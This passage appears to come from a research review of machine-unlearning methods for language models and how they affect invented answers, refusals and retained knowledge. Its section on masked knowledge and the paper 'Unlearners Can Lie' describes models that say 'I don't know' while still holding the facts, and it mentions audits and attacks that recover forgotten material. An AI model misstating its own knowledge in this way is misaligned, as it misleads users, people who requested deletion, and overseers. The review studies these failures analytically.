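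Zhao and colleagues made part of this comparison, using the data about fictional authors. The model trained with an ordinary loss quickly learned to predict the returned values, but the one trained with the modified loss did not. They used the comparison to check what the models memorised, not how the models answered when a record was missing. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the limited and ordinary models had the same search tool, but only the limited model worked with hidden names, so that comparison is uneven too.

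### Knowing what to look up and what to trust

The main objection to removing memorised facts is that a model needs background knowledge to decide what to look up and whether to believe what it finds. For example, Crespin and colleagues point out that it is easy to think of looking up the population of a city such as Paris, but much harder to know what to ask about "9-hydroxyrisperidone" without knowing what kind of thing it is.

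KARLA deals with this by adding a short description of the person or thing, taken from the knowledge base, to the user's prompt. Without this description, the smallest model's score fell from 78.6% to 56.0% on PopQA and from 53.0 to 24.5 on biographies, even though its lookups still worked. The larger models lost less, between 13 and 15 points on PopQA and about 19 or 20 on biographies. Crespin and colleagues conclude that retrieval and memorised knowledge are "entangled rather than substitutable".

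This is reasonable evidence that a model needs some background to look things up well, but it doesn't show that the background must be in the weights. The descriptions came from outside the model and brought the smallest model close to the largest on PopQA. Some of the lost points may also be unrelated to planning lookups, since a description can contain facts that belong in a biography.

Crespin and colleagues tested whether a model answers from a database when it conflicts with the model's memory. They took 400 subjects and replaced all the facts about each with the facts about another subject of the same type, so that Paris might receive London's population and area. They then asked questions about the altered facts. KARLA's 4-billion-parameter model gave the altered answer 96.1% of the time. A model of the same size, without KARLA's training but with the altered facts in its prompt, gave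 it 87.3% of the time. For the most famous subjects, where memory is most likely to conflict with the database, that figure fell to 77.8%, while KARLA's was 95.6%.

Crespin and colleagues consider this a success, because the owner of a database wants corrections to take effect at once. But a system that follows its database this closely will also confidently repeat its errors. The other model's memory was a partial but unreliable check on the altered facts, since some of its answers matched neither the database nor reality.

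Both models started with the same memorised knowledge, so KARLA's closer reliance on the database came from its training and the way it receives facts. A developer can therefore make a model rely largely on its sources without removing what it has memorised. Following the database will prevent more false statements than it causes if the records are more accurate than the model's memory. But when a record is wrong, a model that has memorised nothing on the subject can't use its own knowledge to catch the error.

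## What removing knowledge after training does to answers

Filtering and external databases work only if a developer plans for them before or during training. A finished model may already contain someone's private details, a copyrighted book or instructions for growing a pathogen, and retraining it without that material usually costs too much. Unlearning costs less because it adjusts the finished model's weights instead. Researchers developed it for privacy, copyright and safety, not to reduce false answers, and most methods specify only what the model should stop saying.

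### A loss with two parts

Training uses both the forget set (what to remove) and the retain set (what to keep), and lowers a combined loss, which Gu and colleagues write in this form:

unlearning loss = average forget loss (forget set) + λ × average retain loss (retain set)

The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the retain loss. This loss is usually either the ordinary training loss, which is lower when the model predicts the retained answers well, or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. The main families of methods differ in the forget loss.

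Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering the logarithm of the right answer's probability instead of raising it. The logarithm has no lower limit, because it approaches minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep changing the model long after it has stopped giving the answer, and these later updates damage its language in general.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, applies the same push but eases off as it succeeds. Differentiating the NPO loss as given by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, shows that each example's push has this weight:

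weight = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

Here r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β (beta) is a setting, 0.1 in the experiments. The weight starts at 1. If each token of a ten-token answer becomes a tenth as likely, r is one ten-billionth and the weight drops to about 0.18.

### Where the probability goes

Neither loss specifies what the model should say instead. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 100%, so lowering the probability of the right answer raises the total probability of the others. Suppose a model has four possible replies to a question about an author's birthplace. The table uses invented percentages to show two ways of lowering the probability of the right answer, Brussels, to 3%.

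| Reply | Before | Only the right answer's score lowered | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels (right) | 80 | 3 | 3 |
| London | 10 | 49 | 77 |
| Paris | 6 | 29 | 14 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 19 | 6 |

A model computes a score for each reply and converts the scores into probabilities. If training lowers only the score for Brussels, the other three replies stay in the same proportion to one another. "I don't know" rises from 4% to 19%, but false answers rise from 16% to 78%. By the earlier accounting, the unknown share has grown and the guessing rate is still 80%.

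Gradient ascent on the scores does worse. Each step lowers the right answer's score and raises every other reply's score in proportion to that reply's current probability. London starts ahead of the other alternatives, so it gains fastest and its lead keeps growing. After seven steps of size 1, London's probability is 77%, while that of "I don't know" has peaked at about 10% and fallen to 6%.

A real model builds its answers from tokens and uses the same weights for many questions, so its probabilities won't move as neatly as in the example. But the example shows why a model that forgets an answer may not admit ignorance. Such admissions become common only if they were already the most likely alternative or if the training rewards them directly.

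Gu and colleagues used unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then asked open questions about it. The original model refused or expressed uncertainty on 1.85% of the questions. After RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal activity, it did so on 1.36%, even though RMU had removed the knowledge effectively by their multiple-choice test.

### Gibberish, invention and substitution

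The removal method affects what the model says in place of the right answer. One example from Gu and colleagues concerns Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of cardiovascular risks. The model responded with abnormal repeated tokens after NPO and with a made-up description of the drug after RMU.

Gradient ascent and NPO tend to produce broken text, such as repeated symbols, which is useless to the person asking but unlikely to mislead anyone. In the same experiments, models trained with these methods put most of the probability for the first token on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. The probability is concentrated as in the four-answer example, but the most likely token is often not a sensible answer.

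RMU works on the model's hidden states instead of its output probabilities. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), it pushes the hidden states for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction and keeps those for retained text close to what they were. On Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, this reduced accuracy on questions about biological and cyber threats but largely preserved scores on a broad knowledge test. The model also stays fluent, which probably explains why it makes things up. It can still write a description of a drug after losing the information about which drug it is describing.

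Yuan and colleagues propose an alternative that specifies where the probability should go. They train the model to spread it evenly over every token in the vocabulary, as a model with random weights would. An even spread favours neither false answers nor "I don't know". In the biology test by Gu and colleagues, a model trained this way refused only 3.6% of the questions.

Substitution methods train the model to give a plausible alternative to the fact, so they produce a false answer by design. Gu and colleagues consider this more misleading for users than an open statement of uncertainty. The replacement may also be hard to control. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, give the example of training a model to call Einstein an artist instead of a physicist. It might then call him a scientist, which leaks the fact, or a dancer, which is a new error. (Replacing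 a false association with a true one is a separate use of these tools.)

Refusal training, which rewards "I don't know" directly, avoids the problem of unspecified replies but can leave the knowledge in place.

### TOFU and the retrained model

Testing whether a model has forgotten something requires knowing exactly where the model learned it. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, solves this problem by using 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, then apply unlearning to 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They also fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on only the remaining authors, as a stand-in for a model that never saw the forgotten data.

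TOFU's main measure, "forget quality", compares the two models. For each forgotten question, it uses several prepared wrong answers and a paraphrase of the right one:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of the paraphrased right answer

The calculation adjusts the probabilities for the length of each answer. A model that retains the fact might assign the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, for a wrong-to-right ratio of about 0.13. A model that doesn't retain it should assign them similar probabilities, for a ratio near 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of ratios across all the forgotten questions in the unlearned and retrained models. The score is high when the test finds little difference.

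Forget quality therefore depends on the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten answers. It doesn't measure the answers the model generates, so a model can score well even if it makes up answers.

Yuan and colleagues found that the retrained model itself hallucinates when asked about the authors it had never seen. GPT-4o judged 74% of its replies to be hallucinations, meaning that they answered the question directly and contradicted the facts. Apologies and admissions of ignorance did not count. In one reply, the model said that an author's father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. In the dataset, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed.

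These names were entirely unfamiliar to the retrained model, but it answered anyway, as the Bielik models did. A likely cause is the fine-tuning, which consisted of at least 3,600 questions about obscure authors. The retained answers supplied the facts each time, much like the all-answers training that made Meta's model guess more. The 74% figure describes a model retrained in this way, and a model that had never seen such authors and had ordinary chat training might decline more often.

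### Should a retrained model be the standard?

If a perfectly retrained model invents answers to three quarters of the questions, an unlearning method that matches it will too. Yuan and colleagues conclude that unlearned models should either avoid generating related content or openly show ignorance. They also point to a harm specific to privacy. Someone who asks a company to erase their details may find the model giving false ones instead, and may have to reveal the truth to correct them. That person also can't tell whether the unlearning caused the false answer or it was an ordinary error.

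Tan and colleagues object to the forget quality measure because it assumes that a well-unlearned model should behave like a retrained one. They argue that this may not hold where a refusal, a minimal reply or silence would serve users better. Their own method aims for such replies and scores only 0.17 on forget quality. The highest-scoring method in their comparison, at 0.89, gave London as the birthplace of an author born in Brussels.

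Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend the retrained model as the standard for unlearning. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, so that the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without it. They accept the objection, which they attribute to Yuan and colleagues, that a retrained model may hallucinate answers because it lacks evidence, but they call this "orthogonal" to the purpose of unlearning. They treat getting a model to abstain as a separate goal, part of what they call policy and preference design, and say developers who want it should test for it separately.

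Researchers have good reason to distinguish forgetting from failing to give the right answer. If they count every such failure as forgetting, a model that refuses every question appears to have unlearned the data completely, even though its weights still hold it. A model retrained without the deleted data may also answer a question about it correctly because the same fact appears elsewhere in the retained text. In that case, a method that blocks the answer does more than delete the data.

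The choice of standard affects which methods look best. Xu and colleagues describe a matched comparison on TOFU in which GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, strongly suppressed the forgotten answers but produced a model unlike the retrained one. This lowered its privacy score and its overall ranking. Leaving privacy out of the total reversed the ranking in GradDiff's favour.

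Yoon and colleagues' distinction between deletion and factuality weakens the case for removing knowledge to reduce false answers. If the two are separate aims, success at deletion is no evidence that a model states fewer falsehoods. The retrained TOFU model shows that deletion can succeed completely without any gain in factuality.

Forget quality may not penalise refusal as such. The truth ratio divides one probability by another, so it stays the same if a model shifts probability to "I don't know" and lowers the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by the same factor. A refusing model could therefore in principle match the retrained one. The low score of Tan and colleagues' method may instead reflect uneven changes to these probabilities. Many papers judge methods by overlap with the right answer, which can fail to separate an invented birthplace from a refusal because both can score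 near zero.

### Attention shifting

Tan and colleagues propose a method meant to make a model forget facts without making it invent answers. It acts on attention, which determines how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. When a model recalls a memorised fact, much of its attention tends to go to the words that carry meaning, such as a name or a profession.

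The method first marks those words in the forget set. For TOFU's tidy sentences, software identifies the nouns, verbs and names. For messier text, the method hides each token in turn and measures how much less certain the model becomes. It then calculates a target attention pattern by shrinking the share that goes to marked words and rescaling everything to add up to 100%. If marked words get 60% of the attention and the method cuts that share by 99%, they keep 0.6 points against 40 for the other words. After rescaling, the marked words get about 1.5% and the rest get 98.5%.

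Small added modules learn to reproduce this attention pattern while the original weights stay fixed. On retained text, they learn a pattern that slightly strengthens attention to the meaningful words. The total loss is a weighted average of the losses for these two aims.

GPT-4 checked each reply for forgotten content and for coherent but false information. With attention shifting, both rates were 0%. The hallucination rate rose to 5–7% when the researchers reworded the questions or added noise.

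The comparison included two methods that adjust output scores. IHL penalises the right token and promotes likely substitutes. ULD trains a small assistant model on the facts to forget, then subtracts its scores from the main model's. The table shows results after unlearning five authors (100 questions). The overlap column measures how closely replies match the forgotten answers, from 0 to 1. The accuracy columns are percentages, and the first row is calculated from the changes the paper reports.

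| Method | Overlap with forgotten answers | Accuracy, other fictitious authors | Accuracy, real-world facts | Hallucination, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 70 | 83 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 23 | 32 | – |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.15 | 68 | 67 | increased by the retain loss |
| NPO | 0.14 | 26 | 25 | – |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.16 | 35 | 55 | increased by the retain loss |
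| IHL | 0.25 | 33 | 52 | elevated |
| IHL + retain loss | 0.52 | 73 | 78 | elevated |
| ULD | 0.29 | 56 | 50 | elevated |
| Attention shifting | 0.16 | 76 | 80 | 0% |

These rows use the ordinary training loss as the retain loss. With the other common retain loss, which penalises drift from the original model's predictions, accuracy on real-world facts was 28% for gradient ascent, 54% for NPO and 34% for IHL.

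Attention shifting lost 3 points on real-world facts and gained 6 on the other fictitious authors. IHL with a retain loss came closest, but its replies still overlapped heavily with the answers it was supposed to forget. The other methods lost between 16 and 58 points on real-world facts. The comparison may favor attention shifting, since every method was limited to small added modules and little retained data, and ULD ran without the data preparation that its developers use.

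The hallucination score of zero means only that GPT-4 found no coherent falsehoods, since blank and garbled replies passed. Asked where the fictitious author Evelyn Desmet was born, the model replied "Nobody knows". Asked about her genre, it replied "blank", and asked about another author's themes, it replied "nobody". That word also appears throughout the gibberish that gradient ascent and NPO produced, so it may be a by-product of the training more than an admission of ignorance. Tan and colleagues' results rule out fluent invention on these questions but don't include a refusal rate. They also tested a 13-billion-parameter model on medical questions, but reported only forgetting and retained accuracy, not hallucination.

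The most informative result for the proposed remedy comes from varying the strength of the suppression:

| Cut in attention to marked words (%) | Fall in overlap with the right answers (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.3 | 62 |
| 40 | 73.2 | 59 |
| 60 | 86.6 | 61 |
| 80 | 89.8 | 48 |
| 99 | 98.8 | 0 |

Even slight suppression removed most of the right answers, and the model mostly replaced them with false ones. The model stopped inventing answers only when suppression was nearly total. The hallucination rate also fell as the method suppressed a larger share of the words, from 65% at a fifth of the words to 26% at two fifths and zero at three fifths.

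This pattern fits the idea that partial knowledge produces more false answers than none, and unlike comparisons between large and small models, it comes from changing one model by degrees. But the experiment varied the model's access to the words in a question, not the number of facts it held. At the strongest setting, the model may have stopped inventing answers because it could no longer form one about the subject, without any signal that it lacked the fact. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model can't reconstruct the target with almost no attention on the content words. They also acknowledge that the method suppresses behaviour and may leave traces of the knowledge inside the model.

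### Damage to knowledge that should stay

When unlearning destroys facts a model was meant to keep, it adds to the questions the model can answer falsely. ULD's general accuracy fell from 83% to 50%, so the share of questions it could not answer correctly rose from 17% to 50%. It would therefore give more false answers about subjects it was not meant to forget, unless its guessing rate on questions it can't answer fell to about a third of its old level.

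Removing knowledge can make a model invent details or produce broken text about subjects it was meant to retain, even when part of the answer is still correct. After NPO had removed other authors from a model, Yuan and colleagues asked it about a retained author who had written nine novels. It replied that he had published five and listed titles, repeating some of them. A model that had undergone gradient ascent with a retain loss correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but its next sentence broke down into the word "work" repeated over and over. A test that checks only whether the reply contains the right answer would score this second reply as fully correct.

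The damage can also spread to facts unrelated to the target. Yuan and colleagues had Llama 3 8B forget 20 real people and then tested its general knowledge on TriviaQA. The original model scored 51.1%. It scored 7.4% or less after gradient ascent and zero after NPO, even when these methods were combined with a retain loss. Their own method, which spreads probability evenly, left the score at 48.5%.

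Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell much less. The same gradient-ascent and NPO models scored between 51.8% and 58.8%, compared with 63.8% for the original. Yuan and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA scores fell because the test's short questions and answers resemble the forget set. If so, the training had partly broken the model's ability to answer short questions, and the facts may have survived. TriviaQA scores alone don't separate false answers from refusals and gibberish. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, eight of the nine unlearned models scored lower than the original, which is some evidence against using unlearning to make models more truthful.

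A retain loss limits the harm mainly for the kind of knowledge it samples. In tests by Tan and colleagues, adding retained examples about fictitious authors mainly helped the baselines on other fictitious authors, and adding general facts mainly helped on general facts. Xu and colleagues report that increasing the retain loss's weight in NPO at first improved both retained ability and forget quality, but increasing it further reduced forget quality.

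Real deletion requests would also arrive over time. When Yuan and colleagues removed 1% of the author data in TOFU ten times in succession, gradient ascent and NPO each drove the model's overall usefulness close to zero at some point in the sequence, although NPO had avoided this when removing 10% at once. They traced NPO's collapse to the fact that, after each request, it measured progress against the already damaged model. Always measuring against the original model stabilised the results, but a company that does this has to keep a copy of the model that still holds the data it promised to delete.

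## Testing and training a model to admit what it has forgotten

Most unlearning losses don't specify what a model should say once it has lost a fact. Gu and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call honest unlearning. The model must stay as useful and honest as before on the retain set. On the forget set, it must lose the knowledge, admit that it doesn't know, and keep admitting it when asked again.

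They count three kinds of reply about forgotten material as dishonest. The model may confidently reproduce the forgotten knowledge. It may make something up instead, as the RMU model did when it invented a description of the painkiller Vioxx. Or it may refuse at first, then drop the refusal when the user rewords the question or mildly pushes back. The consistency rule covers only factual or high-risk questions, since varied answers to a creative request do no harm.

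The word "dishonest" doesn't fit the first kind of reply well. If a model correctly describes a pathogen after unlearning, the unlearning has failed, but the answer is true and contains no false claim about the model itself. Only the invented description is a confident false statement about the world.

### Refusals that survive a second question

Gu and colleagues put about 1,200 open questions on hazardous biology to each unlearned model. The rejection rate is the share of questions on which the model refuses or says it is uncertain. After each refusal, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told the model to reply only yes or no. A "yes" or a fresh refusal maintains the first reply, and a "no" or "not sure" abandons it. They then combine the two results:

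refused in both rounds = rejection rate × share of refusals maintained

If a model refuses 80% of the questions and maintains 40% of those refusals, it maintains a refusal on 32% of all the questions (0.80 × 0.40). The 80% refusal rate alone therefore makes the model look more cautious than it is.

A model can fail the second round by answering just "no", which reveals nothing about the forgotten fact. It can also pass just because it tends to agree. The test therefore measures whether a model maintains its refusal, not whether the knowledge is gone.

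### A control for the "I don't know" option

Gu and colleagues let models admit ignorance on multiple-choice questions by adding a fifth option, E, "I don't know," and counted how often each model chose it. They then replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California." A model that chooses E because it lacks the answer should stop choosing it after the change.

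The models trained with gradient ascent or NPO failed this control. On Llama 3 8B, the NPO model chose "I don't know" on 71.0% of the questions and the irrelevant sentence about California on 71.1%. Gu and colleagues conclude that such models have learned to avoid options A to D, whatever option E contains. In a test on Zephyr-7B that shuffled the position of the extra option, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%. Choosing at random among the five options would give 20%.

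Of the six models in the shuffled test, only the original clearly responded to the meaning of the "I don't know" option. It chose that option on 9.9% of the questions and the irrelevant sentence on 3.7%. After RMU, the model chose them on 18.3% and 15.5%. It chose "I don't know" more often mostly because its choices had become more random.

### How nine methods fell short

None of the nine unlearning methods that Gu and colleagues tested met the full standard. Four of the five gradient-ascent methods severely damaged the model. The original Zephyr model answered 1,591 general-knowledge questions correctly, while each of the four resulting models answered 53. These four also followed none of the instructions in a separate test, where the original followed 99%. The fifth method, SimNPO, did less damage, leaving the model with 1,332 correct answers.

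Three other methods disrupt the model's internal states or flatten its predictions. Models treated this way kept most of their general knowledge but rarely admitted ignorance. The best of the three methods was BLUR, a variant of RMU. After BLUR, the model refused 8.8% of the questions about hazardous biology and maintained its refusal on 6.6%. After RMU, it maintained a refusal on only about two of the 1,200 questions. Telling the models to refuse when unsure did not solve the problem.

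The ninth method, refusal training, had the opposite fault. It produced refusals without removing the knowledge.

### Masked knowledge

Refusal training trains a model on questions about the forget set paired with refusals. It raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the biology questions from 5.9% to 15.0%, but the model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%. The training had masked the knowledge without removing it, and the model maintained only about a third of its refusals in the second round.

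Masking reduces false statements about the world, but a model that says "I don't know" when it does know misstates what it knows. A user who wants the fact doesn't get it, and a person who asked a company to delete the fact is misled into thinking it is gone.

Gu and colleagues trained the model on ten refusals, including "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." A model that knows the answer can still say this honestly, because the sentence expresses a policy rather than ignorance. But their software counts "I can't answer" and "I don't know" as the same kind of reply, and the follow-up question asks whether the model is sure it doesn't know. A model that refused on policy grounds but still knew the answer could truthfully say "no", and would fail.

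Removing the knowledge first did not make trained refusals stable. When Gu and colleagues applied refusal training after RMU, the model refused 63.4% of the questions but maintained only 41% of those refusals, so it refused 26.2% of the questions in both rounds. Some of this instability may also come from refusals in which the model did not claim ignorance.

### Are these replies lies?

*Unlearners Can Lie*, by Gu and colleagues, defines honest unlearning by the content and consistency of a model's replies alone. The definition includes neither of the MASK benchmark's conditions for a lie, which are a contrary belief and an intent to mislead. Readers could therefore object to the paper's title on the grounds that a lie requires intent.

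The objection to calling these replies lies is strongest for invented answers. A model that has lost the facts about Vioxx has no belief about the drug that its description could contradict, so the description is an error. Masking knowledge is closer to lying, because a model that says "I don't know" but answers multiple-choice questions correctly shows evidence of a belief that its reply contradicts. But its developers rewarded that reply to questions of this kind, and none of these experiments tests whether the model aims to mislead anyone. "Inaccurate about itself" therefore describes the evidence better than "lying", though the replies are still worth measuring because they can mislead users without any such aim.

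### What audits still find

Testing for masked knowledge requires a method that a refusal can't block. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, used forced choice, comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters A to D so that it can't decline. They had taught facts about fictitious people to an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images as well as text.

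One of their controls changed only the prompt, telling the model to reply "I don't know". The model refused all 120 questions, but when forced to choose an answer, it picked the right one 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 64.2% for the same model without the prompt. The prompt didn't change the model's weights, so both versions had the same knowledge, and the forced-choice test missed some of it. A high forced-choice score is therefore good evidence that knowledge remains, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is gone.

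Other audits examine a model's hidden states. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes to predict from these states whether a text belonged to the forget set. They defined residual knowledge as the information about forget-set membership that the original and unlearned models share, measured in bits. The answer to an evenly split yes-or-no question contains one bit. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a model retrained without the forget set. Attacks that try to recover forgotten material were more successful when residual knowledge was higher.

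These figures show that a model can still recognise the texts, not that it still holds the facts in them. It could recognise an author's name after losing every fact about the author. That trace is a privacy leak, but it could also help the model be honest by indicating which questions it can no longer answer.

Goel and colleagues do use the trace to decide when a system should abstain, but their rule serves privacy. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a text belongs to the forget set, according to probes on the original and the unlearned model:

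risk = ½ × (p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

The risk is high when both probes recognise the text. For one fictitious author, the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.85, which gives a risk of 0.82. For another, whom the model had apparently forgotten, they were 0.95 and 0.17, which gives a risk of 0.12, about the same as for an author in the retain set. The system would therefore decline questions about the first author and answer questions about the second, even though the model is more likely to invent answers about the second. As a privacy safeguard, the rule worked better than abstaining when the model's next-token predictions were uncertain. It raised forget quality, which measures similarity to a retrained model, from 0.72 to 0.83, while the uncertainty rule reached 0.77.

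A forgotten fact may also be recoverable from facts that remain. A model might no longer output that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still output that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wei, Niu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, 2025) tested this with 200 real-world facts per model. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts, collected those it still affirmed with confidence, and had a stronger model rate how well they supported the missing fact. In most of their tests, counting these related facts reduced the measured effect of unlearning by at least 20%.

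In one case, a model became unsure after unlearning whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. A stronger model inferred the missing link from these answers. Since the unlearned model did not have to make the inference itself, the experiment doesn't show whether "I don't know" would have been false. That answer may have been accurate if the model couldn't connect the two facts on its own.

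Removing the supporting facts as well makes forgetting more thorough but creates more gaps. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared three choices on Gemma 4 31B, using facts from the Harry Potter books. The table gives results for NPO with a retain loss. Effectiveness is 1 when every known route to the forgotten fact is broken, and the last column shows how often the model's answers about nearby facts stayed the same.

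| Facts removed | Effectiveness | Nearby answers unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.387 | 92.6 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6 |
| Targets and a small set that breaks every route found | 0.583 | 84.4 |

Wang and colleagues choose the small set by treating the supporting facts as links in a network and cutting the set of links with the lowest total weight that disconnects the target. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident in it. Their score treats a route as broken if the model gives a wrong answer about any fact on it, so a new false statement can count as successful forgetting. Deeper removal therefore needs a separate check of the model's answers about the extra facts removed.

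### ReVa

Gu and colleagues propose ReVa (Refusal-Vector Alignment), which trains a model's hidden states instead of its exact words. The method starts with a model that has already undergone RMU. The researchers gave this model 20 questions it could not answer, such as how many neurons were in the brain of a particular John Smith, and instructed it to admit uncertainty. They recorded the hidden states just before each reply and averaged them to get a "refusal direction".

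ReVa then pushes the hidden states for forget-set text towards this direction, r, instead of RMU's random one:

ReVa loss = average over forget-set tokens of |hidden state − c × r|²

The number c sets how strong the push is. A heavily weighted retain loss protects the rest of the model's knowledge. ReVa worked best at layer 18 of Zephyr's 32 layers. Training took about 6 minutes on two graphics processors, compared with 4 minutes for RMU and 211 for refusal training.

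The table shows how each method affected Zephyr. The general-knowledge column gives the number of correct answers.

| Method | Refused, first round (%) | Refused, both rounds (%) | General knowledge | Instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1,591 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1,597 | 98.4 |
| RMU + refusal training | 63.4 | 26.2 | 1,512 | 86.8 |
| RMU + ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 | 1,592 | 94.6 |
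| BLUR + ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 | – | – |

Models trained with ReVa initially refused about as often as models given refusal training, but their refusals were much more stable, and they kept their general knowledge. ReVa combined with BLUR maintained 98% of its refusals. The gains did not extend to multiple-choice questions. In the layer-by-layer results, the ReVa model chose "I don't know" on 3.2% of these questions and the irrelevant sentence on 3.5%. When asked to reconsider a multiple-choice answer, it kept its choice 36% of the time, compared with 87% for the original model.

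Refusals also became less frequent as conversations went on. In a separate test with reworded follow-up questions, the RMU and ReVa model refused 64.0% of the time in the first round, 51.5% in the second and 25.5% in the fifth. Gu and colleagues describe this as slowing the decline rather than preventing it.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many false answers each model gives. On the four-option biology test, the original model scored 64.7% and the ReVa model 30.6%. Correcting for lucky guesses lowers those scores to about 53% and 7%. If the models answer the same shares of the open questions correctly, and every other reply that isn't a refusal is false, the original gives about 45 false answers per hundred questions. RMU alone, with as little knowledge as the ReVa model, gives about 91, and ReVa about 32. Unlearning without trained refusals would therefore roughly double the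 false answers. Adding ReVa would bring them below the starting level, but the model would lose nearly all its correct answers on the subject. Open questions are harder than multiple-choice ones, and some of the other replies are vague or garbled, so the direction of these changes is much more reliable than their size.

### Forgetting and refusing as separate aims

ReVa first removes the knowledge and then adds the refusals. Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the model to forget and to refuse at the same time, but with separate losses. Their goal is "honest ignorance", in which the model has lost the fact, says so, and still answers other questions.

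The first loss, which resembles NPO, lowers the probability of the answer, such as the name "Jasper Norwood", without targeting the rest of the sentence. The second teaches the refusal. A frozen copy of the model receives a prompt saying that it doesn't recognise the person and must not guess. The model being trained writes its own replies and learns to match the copy's predictions at each token. If a reply contains part of the forgotten name, the copy tends to complete it, so the software blocks the name's tokens from the copy's predictions. A third loss uses questions about other people, for which the copy receives the right answer.

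The next table shows the results of leaving out one part at a time, using Qwen3-VL 8B. GPT-4o-mini scored refusals from 0 to 5, where a high score means a suitable admission of ignorance and a 1 or 2 means an unsupported guess.

| Version | Forced-choice accuracy, forgotten (%) | Refusal score | Accuracy, retained (%) | Refused, retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.2 | – | 59.8 | – |
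| Full method | 15.8 | 4.42 | 62.3 | 1.2 |
| Without lowering the answer's probability | 50.0 | 4.10 | 49.2 | 0.5 |
| Without refusal learning | 58.3 | 1.09 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| Without blocking the forgotten name | 21.7 | 4.50 | 57.0 | 0.4 |
| Without retained questions | 8.3 | 5.00 | 2.2 | 100.0 |

The version without refusal learning had both failures. It mostly guessed wrongly in open answers but could still pick the right answer from a list 58% of the time, so a model can invent an answer about something it has not forgotten. The result also suggests that forgetting and refusing are less separate than the method's name implies, since lowering the answer's probability removed little knowledge until the researchers also trained the model to refuse.

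The full method's accuracy of 15.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing. If the model had learned to rank the right answer last, anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the answer, so Chen and colleagues checked for this. The model ranked the right answer last 24% of the time, and its accuracy was 27.7% when they rotated the order of the options. Both figures are close to chance.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the forgetting did not carry over well to new photographs. On a test set with reworded questions and altered images of the forgotten people, the model still chose correctly 40.0% of the time, down from 60.8%. Rewording alone probably wasn't the cause, because accuracy stayed below 4% in a separate test that kept the original images. Forgetting carried over much better in a 4-billion-parameter version, whose accuracy on the altered set fell from 49.2% to 7.5%. Forgetting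 also weakened as the researchers removed more people. The larger model's accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell by 57 points when they removed 5% of the profiles, but by only 38 points when they removed 15%.

Chen and colleagues also report an "honest refusal" score, the share of questions that a model both refuses and gets wrong under forced choice. FASD scored 58.3% and the control that only changed the prompt scored 56.7%, but the control refused every question. The share of refusals for which the model had the wrong answer under forced choice better indicates whether an "I don't know" is true. That share was 83% for FASD and 57% for the control.

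### Self-knowledge or a learned response?

A high refusal rate on questions about forgotten material has at least two possible explanations. The model may detect that it lacks the answer, or it may have learned to refuse whenever a certain topic or person comes up. Refusing by topic works when a whole subject is missing, as with the models trained without medical text, but not when the gaps are scattered.

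One experiment by Gu and colleagues is evidence that the topic alone does not cause the refusals. When they applied ReVa to a model that had not undergone RMU, it refused only 2.4% of the biology questions and kept all of its knowledge. Refusals on the same subject became common only after RMU. They may still depend on the disturbance that RMU causes in the model's hidden states, which could affect harmless biology that the model still knows. ReVa may also have been too weak to change an intact model.

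FASD makes a finer distinction, because the forgotten and retained questions ask for the same kinds of detail about similar fictitious people. The 8-billion-parameter model replied with exactly "I don't know" to 70% of the forgotten multiple-choice questions and wrongly refused 1.2% of the retained ones, so it can't have learned to refuse biographical questions in general. But it may have learned which people to refuse questions about, without checking whether it holds a particular fact.

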